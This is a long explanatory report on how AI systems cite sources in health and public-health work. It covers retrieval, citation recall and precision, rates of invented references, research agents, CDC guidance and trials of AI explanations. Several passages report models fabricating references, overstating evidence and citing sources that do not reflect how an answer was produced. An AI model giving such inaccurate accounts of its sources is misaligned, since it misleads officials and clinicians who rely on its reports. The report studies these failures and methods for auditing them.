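Software then splits each document into short passages, which can separate a rule from its exception. If one passage ends with "5 days" and the next begins with the sentence on weakened immune systems, the search may find only the rule.

In the most common setup, which *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes, the software turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the question and looks for the passages whose vectors are closest. A standard measure of closeness between two vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine similarity,

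(*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

which is 1 when both point in the same direction. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the search can go wrong. Suppose the nurse's question has the vector (0.8, 0.6), the passage on children has (1, 0), and a passage on when infected adults may return to work has (0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1, so the similarities are

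children: 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80

adults: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96

and the wrong passage comes first, perhaps because it uses the same words about staying home.

The system then selects the passages that the model will see. If it takes only the closest one, it leaves out the rule for children, but if it takes thirty, it includes the rule along with a lot of material that the model can confuse with it. A language model can also make the selection. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on heart disease and diabetes guidelines, using a model that chose sections by reading short summaries of them. The model found the right section more often than vector or keyword search did, and returned fewer sections.

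Even with the passages in its input, the model can drop a condition, state a cautious finding too strongly or add something it learned in training. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* describes two models that drafted updates to a cancer treatment guideline. Both tended to overstate the evidence, often calling modest effects "practice-changing", and one of them took the wrong data from a study 15 times.

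Some systems have the model cite sources as it writes, while others look for a matching source once the text is finished. If the model chooses from a numbered list of retrieved passages, the software can reject any number that isn't on the list, so the model can cite the wrong passage but can't invent one. A model that writes out the authors, title and journal itself can produce a convincing reference to an article that doesn't exist.

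### Existence, support and use

A quick search will usually show whether a cited source exists, but someone has to read the relevant passage to find out whether it supports the statement. A source can also support a statement that the model wrote without using it. For example, the model may have learned the 5-day rule in training, then cited the department's guidance because it contains the same number.

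Whether the model used the cited passage matters little to the nurse, who can confirm that the answer is right, but the department needs to know what will happen when it changes the rule. If it replaces the guidance with a version that requires 7 days, a model that answers from its training data may keep answering "5 days" and cite the new document. Staff can check for this in advance by putting a copy of the guidance altered to say "6 days" into a test version of the system. If the answer changes to 6, the model used the passage, and if it stays at 5, the number came from somewhere else. A citation, like the reasons a model gives for its answers, can therefore be plausible without faithfully reflecting how the model produced the answer.

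Alu (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, proposes a system that restricts the model to passages retrieved from verified sources and logs all those passages with the answer. The proposal is a design without a prototype. The log would be useful for showing which passages the model had available, but it wouldn't show which of them shaped the answer. Restricting the model's inputs also doesn't erase what it learned in training.

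*When fluency outpaces provenance* adds the question of whether a source's date, study design, population and institutional authority make it adequate for the reader's purpose. An anonymous blog post may be real, support the statement and be the source the model used, but still be a poor basis for a school's rules.

### Citation recall and precision

Researchers usually measure citation support with two numbers. Citation recall is the share of statements needing a source that are supported by the sources they cite. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

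Suppose an answer makes 10 statements that need a source. Eight of them carry one citation each, and the cited source supports the statement in 6 cases. Then

recall = 6 ÷ 10 = 60%

precision = 6 ÷ 8 = 75%

A developer who reports only precision or only recall can make a system look better than it is. If the system deleted its two bad citations, precision would rise to 100%, but four statements would still lack support. If it instead added two irrelevant sources to a statement that already had a good one, recall would stay at 60%, but precision would fall to 60% (6 of 10 citations) and the reader would have more to check.

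Neither number shows whether the model used its sources or whether it missed important evidence. An answer based on one old study can score 100% on both. Both numbers also depend on what the grader counts as support. If a statement gives a rule, an age limit and a starting date, and the source confirms only the rule, only a lenient grader will accept the citation.

### How often references lead nowhere

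Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested 53,090 web addresses cited by ten commercial systems. They counted an address as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had never stored a copy. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of addresses were invented by this measure, though a few of those pages may have existed without being archived. In total, 5% to 18% of addresses didn't work, including those of pages that had since disappeared.

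In a test of three models on questions from 32 fields, medicine had one of the highest rates of failed web addresses. In medicine, the rate was 17.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Small clinical studies show that invented journal references depend heavily on the tool and the request:

- *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* covers questions about an operation on young boys. All 47 references from OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, were real, while DeepSeek fabricated 13 of 39. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none, but 34 of its 40 were mentions of guidelines too vague to look up.
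- *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, on cardiology, found no invented references in lists of up to ten. In longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten, or 17%, all of them after the eleventh reference and nine of them on one broad, emerging topic.
- *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 beat the average senior trainee on an orthopaedics exam, but that a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented, even when its answers were correct.

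These studies used different questions and definitions, so their results can't be used to rank the tools. The cardiology result is the most relevant to public health, because an official who asks for thirty references on a new pathogen is making the kind of request that produced the most invented ones.

Checking whether a cited web address exists is easy to automate. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests each address and looks it up in the archive, and let them correct their own citations. The share of failed addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, largely because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors, but most of those pages turned out to be real. A weaker model used the same program but kept proposing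 addresses that the program had already flagged.

### How often sources support the statements

The best-known measurement for health questions comes from *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which used software called SourceCheckup to test seven language models. The models answered 800 questions representing common medical queries, and the software compared 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses contained at least one statement that the cited sources didn't support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one such statement. Doctors' independent assessments backed up these results.

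The two GPT-4o figures imply that unsupported statements cluster in certain responses. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, only 17% of five-statement responses would be fully supported (0.7⁵), but just over half of GPT-4o's responses were.

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models, including several from 2026 that are newer than GPT-4o. A language model had written the 222 test questions from four US clinical guidelines. Every model received the same guideline sections and had to support each claim with a word-for-word quote. Software checked whether the quote appeared in the guideline, and another language model judged whether it supported every detail of the claim. Zhang and colleagues then searched the same sections for better quotes.

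| Model | Claims with a genuine quote | Claims fully supported by the model's quotes | Claims fully supported after the search for better quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
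| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Most current models can copy a quote accurately, but the quote often leaves out part of what the claim needs. Claude Opus 5's quotes fully supported 37.1% of its claims, though the other claims weren't necessarily false. Its quotes at least partly supported 97.7% of its claims, and for nearly half of all its claims the guideline contained a better quote that the model hadn't chosen. Even counting those better quotes, about 15% of its claims lacked full support. The two weakest models have low figures in the last column mainly because many of their claims had no genuine quote.

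The conditions were also favourable, because each question had an answer in the guidelines and only four documents were involved. A health department asking about a new outbreak will have many sources of uneven quality, and some of its questions will have no answer in any of them. It can still copy the most useful part of this design, the word-for-word quotes, because software can verify them instantly and a reader can judge them without opening the document.

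### Agents that search and write reports

A research agent, often sold as "deep research", runs a series of searches, reads the results and writes a long report with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents on general questions that required several sources. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the facts attributed to it in only 39% to 77% of cases.

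More searching made cited sources less likely to support the models' statements. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on search tool uses from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all links still worked and led to relevant pages, so an official who clicks on a few of them will learn very little about whether the report is right.

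The exact percentages deserve some caution because a language model did the grading, after people had reviewed between 50 and 100 of its judgements. The software also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, so some failures may involve sentences that the citation was not meant to cover. This would not easily explain why support fell so steeply for GPT-5.4 as it searched more.

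Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for the point where citations go wrong. Many of these systems divide the work among several agents. One searches, another takes notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received, and sorted the mistakes into four types:

- The material doesn't support the sentence.
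- The sentence relies on material that had no citation.
- The sentence has no citation, although its material did.
- The sentence cites only some of the sources it needs.

In Nvidia's AI-Q, one of three open-source systems tested, copying snippets from a single page went wrong in 3.8% of cases, but summaries of several pages had mistakes in 62% of sentences. The agent that wrote notes from these summaries had mistakes in 70.8%. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final report. About 31% of those were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as a lost reference. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited material and giving it the original snippets instead of rewritten notes raised citation recall by 5%. Health agencies therefore have good reason to keep the snippets as well as the final report, since the snippets are the closest thing to a record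 of what the system read.

A report with good citations can still reach the wrong conclusion. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) evaluated the conclusions that AI systems wrote. No system scored above 47% on factual precision (the share of its facts that were right) or above 41% on recall (the share of the expected facts that it included).

### Epidemiological reviews and outbreak reports

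The test closest to public health work is *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026). It compares five language models with epidemiologists who reviewed the literature on diseases such as Ebola, Lassa fever and Zika. The models had to select relevant articles from a set of 16,248 and extract figures such as the case fatality ratio, along with the population each figure described. The test did not include writing a cited report.

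The results use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

so a system with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.6 scores 0.69. No model averaged more than 0.67 for filling in the details of a record. Epidemiological figures such as incubation periods were the hardest, with a best score of 0.59. Records of past outbreaks went better, and GPT-5.2 reached 0.84, but that test covered only Lassa and Zika.

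Six epidemiologists also reviewed the records made by the cheapest model, gpt-oss-120b. They judged only 61% of the outbreaks it flagged to be relevant, though 80% of the details in the relevant records were accurate. The model repeatedly failed to distinguish a study's own findings from earlier results the study cited. A summary with this fault would link a real number to a real article but attribute the number to the wrong outbreak or year.

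Missing evidence is harder to spot than a bad citation, because a reader who checks every citation in the finished review will not notice the articles that never reached it. When the same model screened abstracts and then full articles, it kept 81% of the articles that the experts had included, compared with 92% when people screened the abstracts. A complete review took 20 hours, compared with an estimated 385 hours of human work, so a department would have time for people to do the first screening.

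The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has tried AI on scattered information about outbreaks. Its *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026) describes the research as exploratory. AI helped to combine the information faster than manual review, but the Centre wants human oversight before anyone uses such tools in real surveillance.

### What CDC found and what it advises

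CDC evaluated research agents internally during 2025 and then published advice for state, tribal, local and territorial health agencies. According to CDC's *Considerations for Agentic Research in Public Health*, the tools were well suited to some complex tasks, including summarizing the literature on emerging threats, comparing laws across states and drafting public messages. In FedScoop's *CDC releases AI strategy, guidance with eye toward ‘agentic’ uses*, Travis Hoppe, CDC's acting chief AI officer, said that staff often spend three or four hours researching a subject, and that the study found the tool helped with this in some places and fell short in others.

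CDC recommends research agents for clearly defined questions that open sources can answer, when an expert will check the result. It advises against them in these situations:

- The information is behind a paywall or a login, or includes sensitive personal data.
- The task needs precise statistics, such as incidence rates or outbreak models.
- The task needs a legal, clinical or ethical judgement.
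- The agency needs a comprehensive literature review.
- There isn't enough time to refine the request and have an expert review the answer.

A qualified person should verify the sources, facts and conclusions before an agency uses or releases anything, and one person should be accountable for the final product. CDC also tells agencies to save their prompts and track the outputs.

This advice is sensible, and the measured error rates support it. However, the last restriction rules out using the tools in the first hours of an emergency, when a governor might most want a quick report. One of CDC's own sample prompts also fits poorly with the advice. Its stated purpose is to find points for a lawyer to review, but its wording has the tool decide whether CDC may accept the terms of an agreement.

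The guidance gives no error rates, so a health department can't tell how often CDC's reviewers found a false or unsupported citation. *Considerations for GenAI Adoption*, a slide presentation by Rogers, mentions that CDC evaluated Deep Research in partnership with OpenAI, which sells it. The partnership is a good reason to publish the figures behind the findings, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

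### False references in an official report

In May 2025, the US government's Make America Healthy Again Commission, chaired by health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on chronic disease in children that had more than 500 references. A week later, the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the cited sources did not appear to exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist to whom the report attributed a paper on anxiety in adolescents, told NOTUS that she hadn't written it. Other references were real but didn't support the text. One researcher objected that her study had involved college students, not children. The White House said there were formatting issues, and the government replaced the report with a corrected version.

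The false references are well established, but AI's role is partly inferred. The Washington Post found that some web addresses in the references contained a tag that ChatGPT attaches to its citations. This is strong evidence that someone used ChatGPT to collect at least those references. It doesn't show who did so, or whether ChatGPT wrote any of the report's text or invented the seven missing sources. ChatGPT probably did invent those sources, because attributing nonexistent articles to real researchers is a typical failure of language models. In the cancer guideline test, one model invented 12 studies in the same way.

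A routine check would have caught these errors before publication, whatever their cause. At two minutes per reference, looking up 500 references takes about 17 hours. Checking whether each source supports the text takes much longer, because somebody has to read the source.

### Auditing citations by sampling

An agency can check whether every reference exists, mostly with software, and use a random sample to estimate how often the cited sources support the statements. For example, to check AI-written summaries from the past three months, staff could list all the statements that need a source, draw 100 at random and compare each with any passage it cites. They should sample statements rather than citations, because a sample of citations would leave out every statement that has none. Statements without a citation count as unsupported, so the share of sampled statements that are supported is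 an estimate of citation recall.

If 90 of the 100 statements have support, the best estimate is 90%, but another sample would probably give a slightly different number. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. One good formula, the Wilson interval, is

[ p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √( p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

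where p is the share with support, n is the sample size and z is 1.96. With p = 0.9 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 83% to 94%. If the agency requires 95% support, its summaries have failed. If it requires 85%, the sample is too small to settle the matter. A sample of 400 with the same share would narrow the interval to between 87% and 93%.

The formula assumes that the sampled statements are independent, but judging by the GPT-4o figures, errors tend to cluster in particular responses. The agency would therefore learn much less from 100 statements taken from five summaries than from one statement taken from each of 100 summaries. It should also decide beforehand whether partial support counts, since that choice alone changed Claude Opus 5's result from 98% to 37%. Two people should grade each statement separately and then discuss their disagreements.

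At five minutes per statement, grading 100 statements takes each grader a little over eight hours, which is manageable for a large department. Harder material takes longer. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, evaluating and fact-checking the models' answers took between 10 minutes and an hour per review. A language model can do a first pass and pick out suspicious statements, but people should grade the statements used to calculate any rate the agency reports. The automatic method used by Hirsch and colleagues chose the same label as human graders for only 76% of 50 sentences.

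An audit measures a system's overall performance, so it can't show whether every statement in a particular summary is supported. If 90% of statements have support and the errors are independent, a summary with 12 statements has a 28% chance (0.9¹²) that all of them are supported. Someone still has to check every case count, dose and legal requirement in a summary before it goes to the public. Both the audit and these checks need stored copies of the sources, because web pages change or disappear.

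## Do explanations make people's decisions more accurate?

An explanation of a forecast or risk score is useful to a health department only if staff make better decisions with it than without it. To test this, researchers have to show two groups the same predictions and explain them to only one. Many researchers instead compare people who have both predictions and explanations with people who have neither, and so credit the explanations with gains that the predictions alone might have produced. Some studies measure trust, some measure reliance, and only some measure the accuracy of users' decisions.

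### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

The best-known trial is by Jabbour and colleagues (JAMA, 2023). They showed 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the failure. The clinicians judged two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from models the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image explanations of the predictions.

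Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The standard model's predictions raised it by 2.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 5.2), and predictions with explanations raised it by 4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9). The biased models' predictions lowered it by 11.3 points (7.2 to 15.5), or by 9.1 points (4.9 to 13.2) when clinicians also saw explanations. The explanations reduced this loss by about 2.3 points, but the interval includes zero (−2.7 to 7.2).

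That interval is too wide to show that explanations do nothing about errors. They may have slightly reduced accuracy further or recovered nearly two thirds of the loss. But clinicians who saw them still did much worse than with no AI. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which gave clinicians good grounds to discard the model's predictions. An explanation can therefore accurately show what a bad model relies on and still fail to prevent clinicians from being misled.

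### What a hundred experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed them as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

On average, people working with AI did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than people alone (g = 0.64, interval 0.53 to 0.74). Statistical tests suggested that publication bias may inflate the second figure. Explanations from the system made no significant difference to either result.

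Comparing experiments with and without explanations gives weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. These differences could hide a modest effect. Vaccaro and colleagues also treated explanations as a single category, although a heatmap and a list of similar cases give the user very different information.

### Newer trials

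In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. All had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but none were professional dealers. An AI system gave advice that was right for 75% of the listings, and half of the participants also received written explanations of the advice.

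Explanations raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. The odds of a correct decision were 1.16 times as high with explanations as without them, with an interval from 1.00 to 1.33, so the true effect could be close to zero. Measurements of reliance show where the gain came from.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the advice when it was right | 69.9% | 74.6% |
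| Rejected the advice when it was wrong | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Participants agreed more often with a system that was usually right, but did not get better at spotting its mistakes. The small drop in the second row could be due to chance. The best group reached only 66.9% accuracy, so every group would have done better by accepting all of the system's advice.

Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two separate verdicts, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. This raised acceptance of right advice by 4.9 points but lowered rejection of wrong advice by 6.1. Participants treated matching verdicts as confirmation, although the researchers had selected the cars so that the advice was right equally often whether the verdicts matched or not. If *p* is the share of advice that is right, the change in accuracy is

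*p* × 4.9 − (1 − *p*) × 6.1

which is a gain of about 2 points at 75% but turns into a loss once *p* falls below about 55%. If health officials behaved in the same way, a display that had helped them all winter could begin to do harm when a new virus made the model less accurate.

Two clinical studies measured accuracy at three stages: without AI, with the prediction, and with the prediction and an explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, a study of neurosurgeons. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports the second, which compared clinicians' insulin doses with those chosen by three specialists.

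| Task | Participants | No AI | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 25 brain scans (accuracy) | 35 neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Setting insulin doses for 40 cases (average error) | 8 clinicians | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |

Adding an explanation to the prediction did not change accuracy by a statistically significant amount in either study. The conditions also came in a fixed order, so part of any improvement may be due to practice. In the insulin study, measuring only confidence would have made the explanations appear effective, because clinicians rated their own confidence at 7.2 out of 10 without AI, 7.8 with the suggested dose and 8.5 with the explanation as well.

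In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants also saw a prediction first and its explanation afterwards. When the prediction was wrong, 33.7% of their answers were correct both before and after the explanation. When the prediction was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that 30% of participants who saw only predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with explanations written to persuade.

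Collecting the person's and the AI's judgements independently and then combining them may work better than giving the person the AI's advice with an explanation. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), this method was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons. For a group of expert dermatologists, adding explanations to the advice brought no improvement, while the independent method raised accuracy by 3 percentage points.

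Some experiments have more encouraging results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which clinicians received both correct and incorrect recommendations and did better overall with explanations. They could also have done better simply by agreeing more often with a mostly correct system. Greater agreement cannot explain the result in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, where lay people interpreted radiology reports. When both the person and the AI had been wrong, people moved to the right answer after they saw the AI's explanation for its wrong answer.

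### What health researchers usually measure

In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 studies in which people used explanations from working AI systems. They note that most research in the field measures understanding, trust and performance. The studies had 34.5 participants on average, and about half of the purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer. Most did not record participants' knowledge of machine learning. Only one of the 82 had health experts use explanations to audit a model and remove faulty parts, a task a health agency might well need to do.

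Measuring performance is also not enough if all the advice is correct, because someone who accepts everything without reading it gets a perfect score. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain from explanations, but its participants received only correct advice, a limitation that the paper acknowledges.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Thirteen tested how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. This count weights small and large studies equally, so it shows only that the results conflict. Just 13 of the 45 studies analysed correct and incorrect advice separately, five measured attitudes, actions and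 performance together, and two took place in real clinical settings.

The imbalance is greatest in medical imaging. Of 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 33 measured trust directly, and 24 of those found that explanations increased it. Only six directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that they did, two found harm, and the other two found mixed results or no effect. In one that found harm, clinicians accepted the wrong prediction in 86% of deliberately misclassified cases.

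The review counts 23 of 34 results on decisions as positive, including the result for the neurosurgeons. Their accuracy rose by 6 points from start to finish, but 5.2 of those points came before they saw any explanation. The review also describes a test in an emergency department, where 45 physicians received predictions with heatmaps during their normal work. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

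### Why the results differ

One proposed reason is the cost of checking. An analyst who receives an outbreak alert can accept it, check it or redo the analysis herself. Suppose 10% of alerts are false and each false alert wastes 240 minutes of investigation. A check that catches half of the false alerts saves

0.1 × 0.5 × 240 = 12 minutes

per alert on average. If the explanation points to one hospital whose count she can look up in 5 minutes, checking is worthwhile. If she needs 20 minutes to make sense of the chart, she saves time by ignoring it, and if checking takes as long as redoing the analysis, the explanation gives her no advantage. A wrong decision that costs lives would justify a much longer check, but she still needs the time to do it.

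The evidence for this account is indirect. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's reliance depended more on whether they could verify a claim independently than on whether they had an explanation. A breast cancer study of 28 clinicians, reviewed by Ud Din and colleagues, also fits the account because more detailed explanations were harder to understand and lowered diagnostic accuracy. But that study varied the amount of detail, not the effort of checking. Source links may reduce that effort, so experiments on links need separate treatment.

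Another proposal is that an explanation makes a system look competent regardless of what the explanation says. The used-car experiment supports this, because explanations increased acceptance of right and wrong advice about equally. So do three clinical studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues, in which explanations were more likely to reduce performance when the AI was wrong. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports a similar tendency in an income-prediction task, where feature-based explanations seemed to increase overreliance on wrong predictions. Explanations that showed similar cases did better in that task. According to *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), they were the only kind to improve overall performance, but the comparison group had no AI, so much of the improvement may have come from the predictions rather than the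 explanations.

The content of explanations does seem to matter to some extent, which we would not expect if they worked only as a sign of competence. He and colleagues gave their eight clinicians faulty explanations for ten cases, made by shuffling the contributions among the features. The system's benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior doctors. However, their measure of benefit combines accuracy with confidence, and it is sensible for a doctor to lose confidence after reading a nonsensical explanation. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) mentions a 60-person study in which meaningless explanations made it harder for users to judge how well a system performed.

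The third proposal is that explanations help when users know something the model does not. An epidemiologist who knows that a laboratory closed last week can use an explanation to recognise that a forecast relies on that laboratory's missing results. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues offers some support. Combinations of people and AI were more accurate than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46, interval 0.28 to 0.66), but less accurate than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate than people (g = −0.54, interval −0.71 to −0.37).

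One research team ran experiments with the same design on different tasks. In classifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. The combination beat the AI alone only in the bird task, probably because people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. These figures show the effect of combining people with AI, but don't isolate the effect of explanations.

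*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) addresses that question more directly by reanalysing two experiments. All three types of explanation improved people's decisions about whether a text was deceptive. Explanations helped little with decisions about whether a text was positive or negative, because people had already used nearly all the useful information in them. An explanation can therefore also help by supplying information the user lacks. For a health department, a chart that reveals an unexpected dependence on one hospital would be more useful than one confirming that flu rises in winter.

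### An experiment with planted errors

To isolate the effect of explanations, researchers could show every participant the same forecasts, some with planted errors, and randomly assign people to see no explanation, a true one, or a meaningless one. The meaningless explanation would have the same format and length as the true one but could, for example, use the chart from a different week. Participants would write down their own estimate before seeing each forecast, so the researchers could tell whether someone accepted the forecast or already agreed with it.

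Hypothetical results might look like this:

| Group | Right forecasts accepted | Wrong forecasts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 60% |
| Meaningless explanation | 76% | 66% |
| True explanation | 76% | 45% |

Here, adding any explanation, even a meaningless one, raises acceptance of a forecast by 6 points, whether the forecast is right or wrong. The content of a real explanation then lowers acceptance of wrong forecasts by 21 points, for a net fall of 15 points. Without the meaningless explanations for comparison, the researchers would see only the net fall.

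Overall accuracy alone would be misleading. If 75% of the forecasts are right, the group without explanations decides correctly in 62.5% of cases and the group with meaningless charts in 65.5%. The charts contain no information about the forecast, but they seem to help because people who see them agree more often with a model that is usually right.

The planted errors should include some that a true explanation can reveal, such as a duplicated hospital count that heavily influences the forecast, and some that it can't, such as a change in the case definition. The second kind matters because staff may wrongly take a normal-looking chart as proof that the data are sound. Before the experiment, the researchers need to test whether the "true" explanations are faithful. They should also use past data, so that no real decision depends on a planted error.

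Such a trial needs many more people than most of the existing studies had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accepted wrong forecasts from 60% to 50%, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.1² = 384

answers to wrong forecasts, if the answers are independent. They won't be, because some people are more trusting than others. If each person judges six wrong forecasts and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.1, the number grows by a factor of 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5. That makes 576 answers, or 96 people per group and 288 in total, so several health agencies would have to take part.

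### From clinicians to epidemiology teams

Most participants in the existing experiments were clinicians or lay people. In the review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, 75 of the 82 studies involved people with formal medical training. The experiments in the meta-analysis also included students and online workers. An epidemiology team that follows one forecasting model through a winter works under different conditions, so only some of the findings apply to it.

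Explanations could lead epidemiologists, too, to accept more forecasts, both right and wrong. Their knowledge of the subject may not be enough for them to notice odd explanations. The clinicians in the biased-model trial knew that bone density was irrelevant to the diagnosis, but the explanations didn't restore their accuracy to its level without AI.

A forecasting team can spend more time checking a model than the used-car buyers did, who finished all 16 decisions and the questionnaires in a median of 17 minutes. An epidemiologist can telephone a hospital before the department acts on a forecast, and she sees the same model every week. If her team spends ten hours finding out that the model's forecasts reflect a reporting schedule rather than disease, the correction improves every later forecast. A clinician who studies one patient's heatmap may learn nothing that helps with the next patient.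 Explanations could therefore be more useful to a forecasting team than the clinical experiments suggest, mainly for finding recurring faults.

Teams also learn how accurate their forecasts were, which could correct overreliance but could also lead them to trust a model too little. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* cites research in which users' trust fell quickly after errors and was hard to restore even when performance had stabilised. A team might drop a good model after one bad week. Late reports add to this risk, because a forecast that looked too high on Wednesday can turn out to be right three weeks later.

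Epidemiologists often have information that a model lacks, such as which hospital has changed its case definition, but that doesn't necessarily make them better at forecasting admissions. In early 2026, people betting on flu outcomes did worse than the FluSight ensemble. Explanations are therefore more likely to help staff find faulty inputs than improve a forecast based on sound data. In a team discussion, staff could share information that the model lacks, or one confident colleague could persuade the others to ignore a warning. Experiments on individuals can't show which is more likely.

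Researchers could adapt the planted-error experiment to test this. Teams from several agencies would replay a past season from stored data snapshots, one week at a time, receiving late reports in the order they originally arrived. A planted fault would stay in the model until someone found it. The researchers would mainly measure how many weeks each team took to notice the fault and how many of the team's decisions it had changed by then.

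## Do citations help readers tell right answers from wrong ones?

A citation lets readers check an answer against evidence outside the model, but it also changes how the answer looks to people who never open the source. Many people who search for health information now see AI-written answers. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran 11,372 real search queries through Google in seven countries. Google returned an AI-written answer for 51% of the health queries, but for only 1% of those that mentioned Covid.

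The participants in the experiments on citations were members of the public, so the results apply to health officials only with caution.

### Trust in good and bad links

Li and Aral also ran an experiment with 4,927 people representative of US adults. They preregistered it, fixing their plan before collecting data. Participants read answers that Google's AI had given to nine questions, mostly on public policy, though one asked how often adults need vaccines. Some saw the answers without references. Others saw references with clickable links, which the researchers randomly made either valid or invalid (broken or invented). Participants rated several qualities of each answer, including how accurate, believable and complete it was, and how willing they were to share it with a friend.

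Li and Aral found that links increased both trust and willingness to share, with no difference between valid and invalid links. The increase was larger among people with less education. When the nine questions were analyzed separately, the increase was statistically significant for only three, and not for the questions on vaccines and universal healthcare. But each question had only a fraction of the ratings, so the analysis could easily have missed a real effect, and the result doesn't show that readers treat health links more carefully.

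The experiment varied the links that came with an answer but kept the text the same. It therefore shows that readers give an answer credit for links that lead nowhere, but it can't show whether links make people accept more or fewer false answers.

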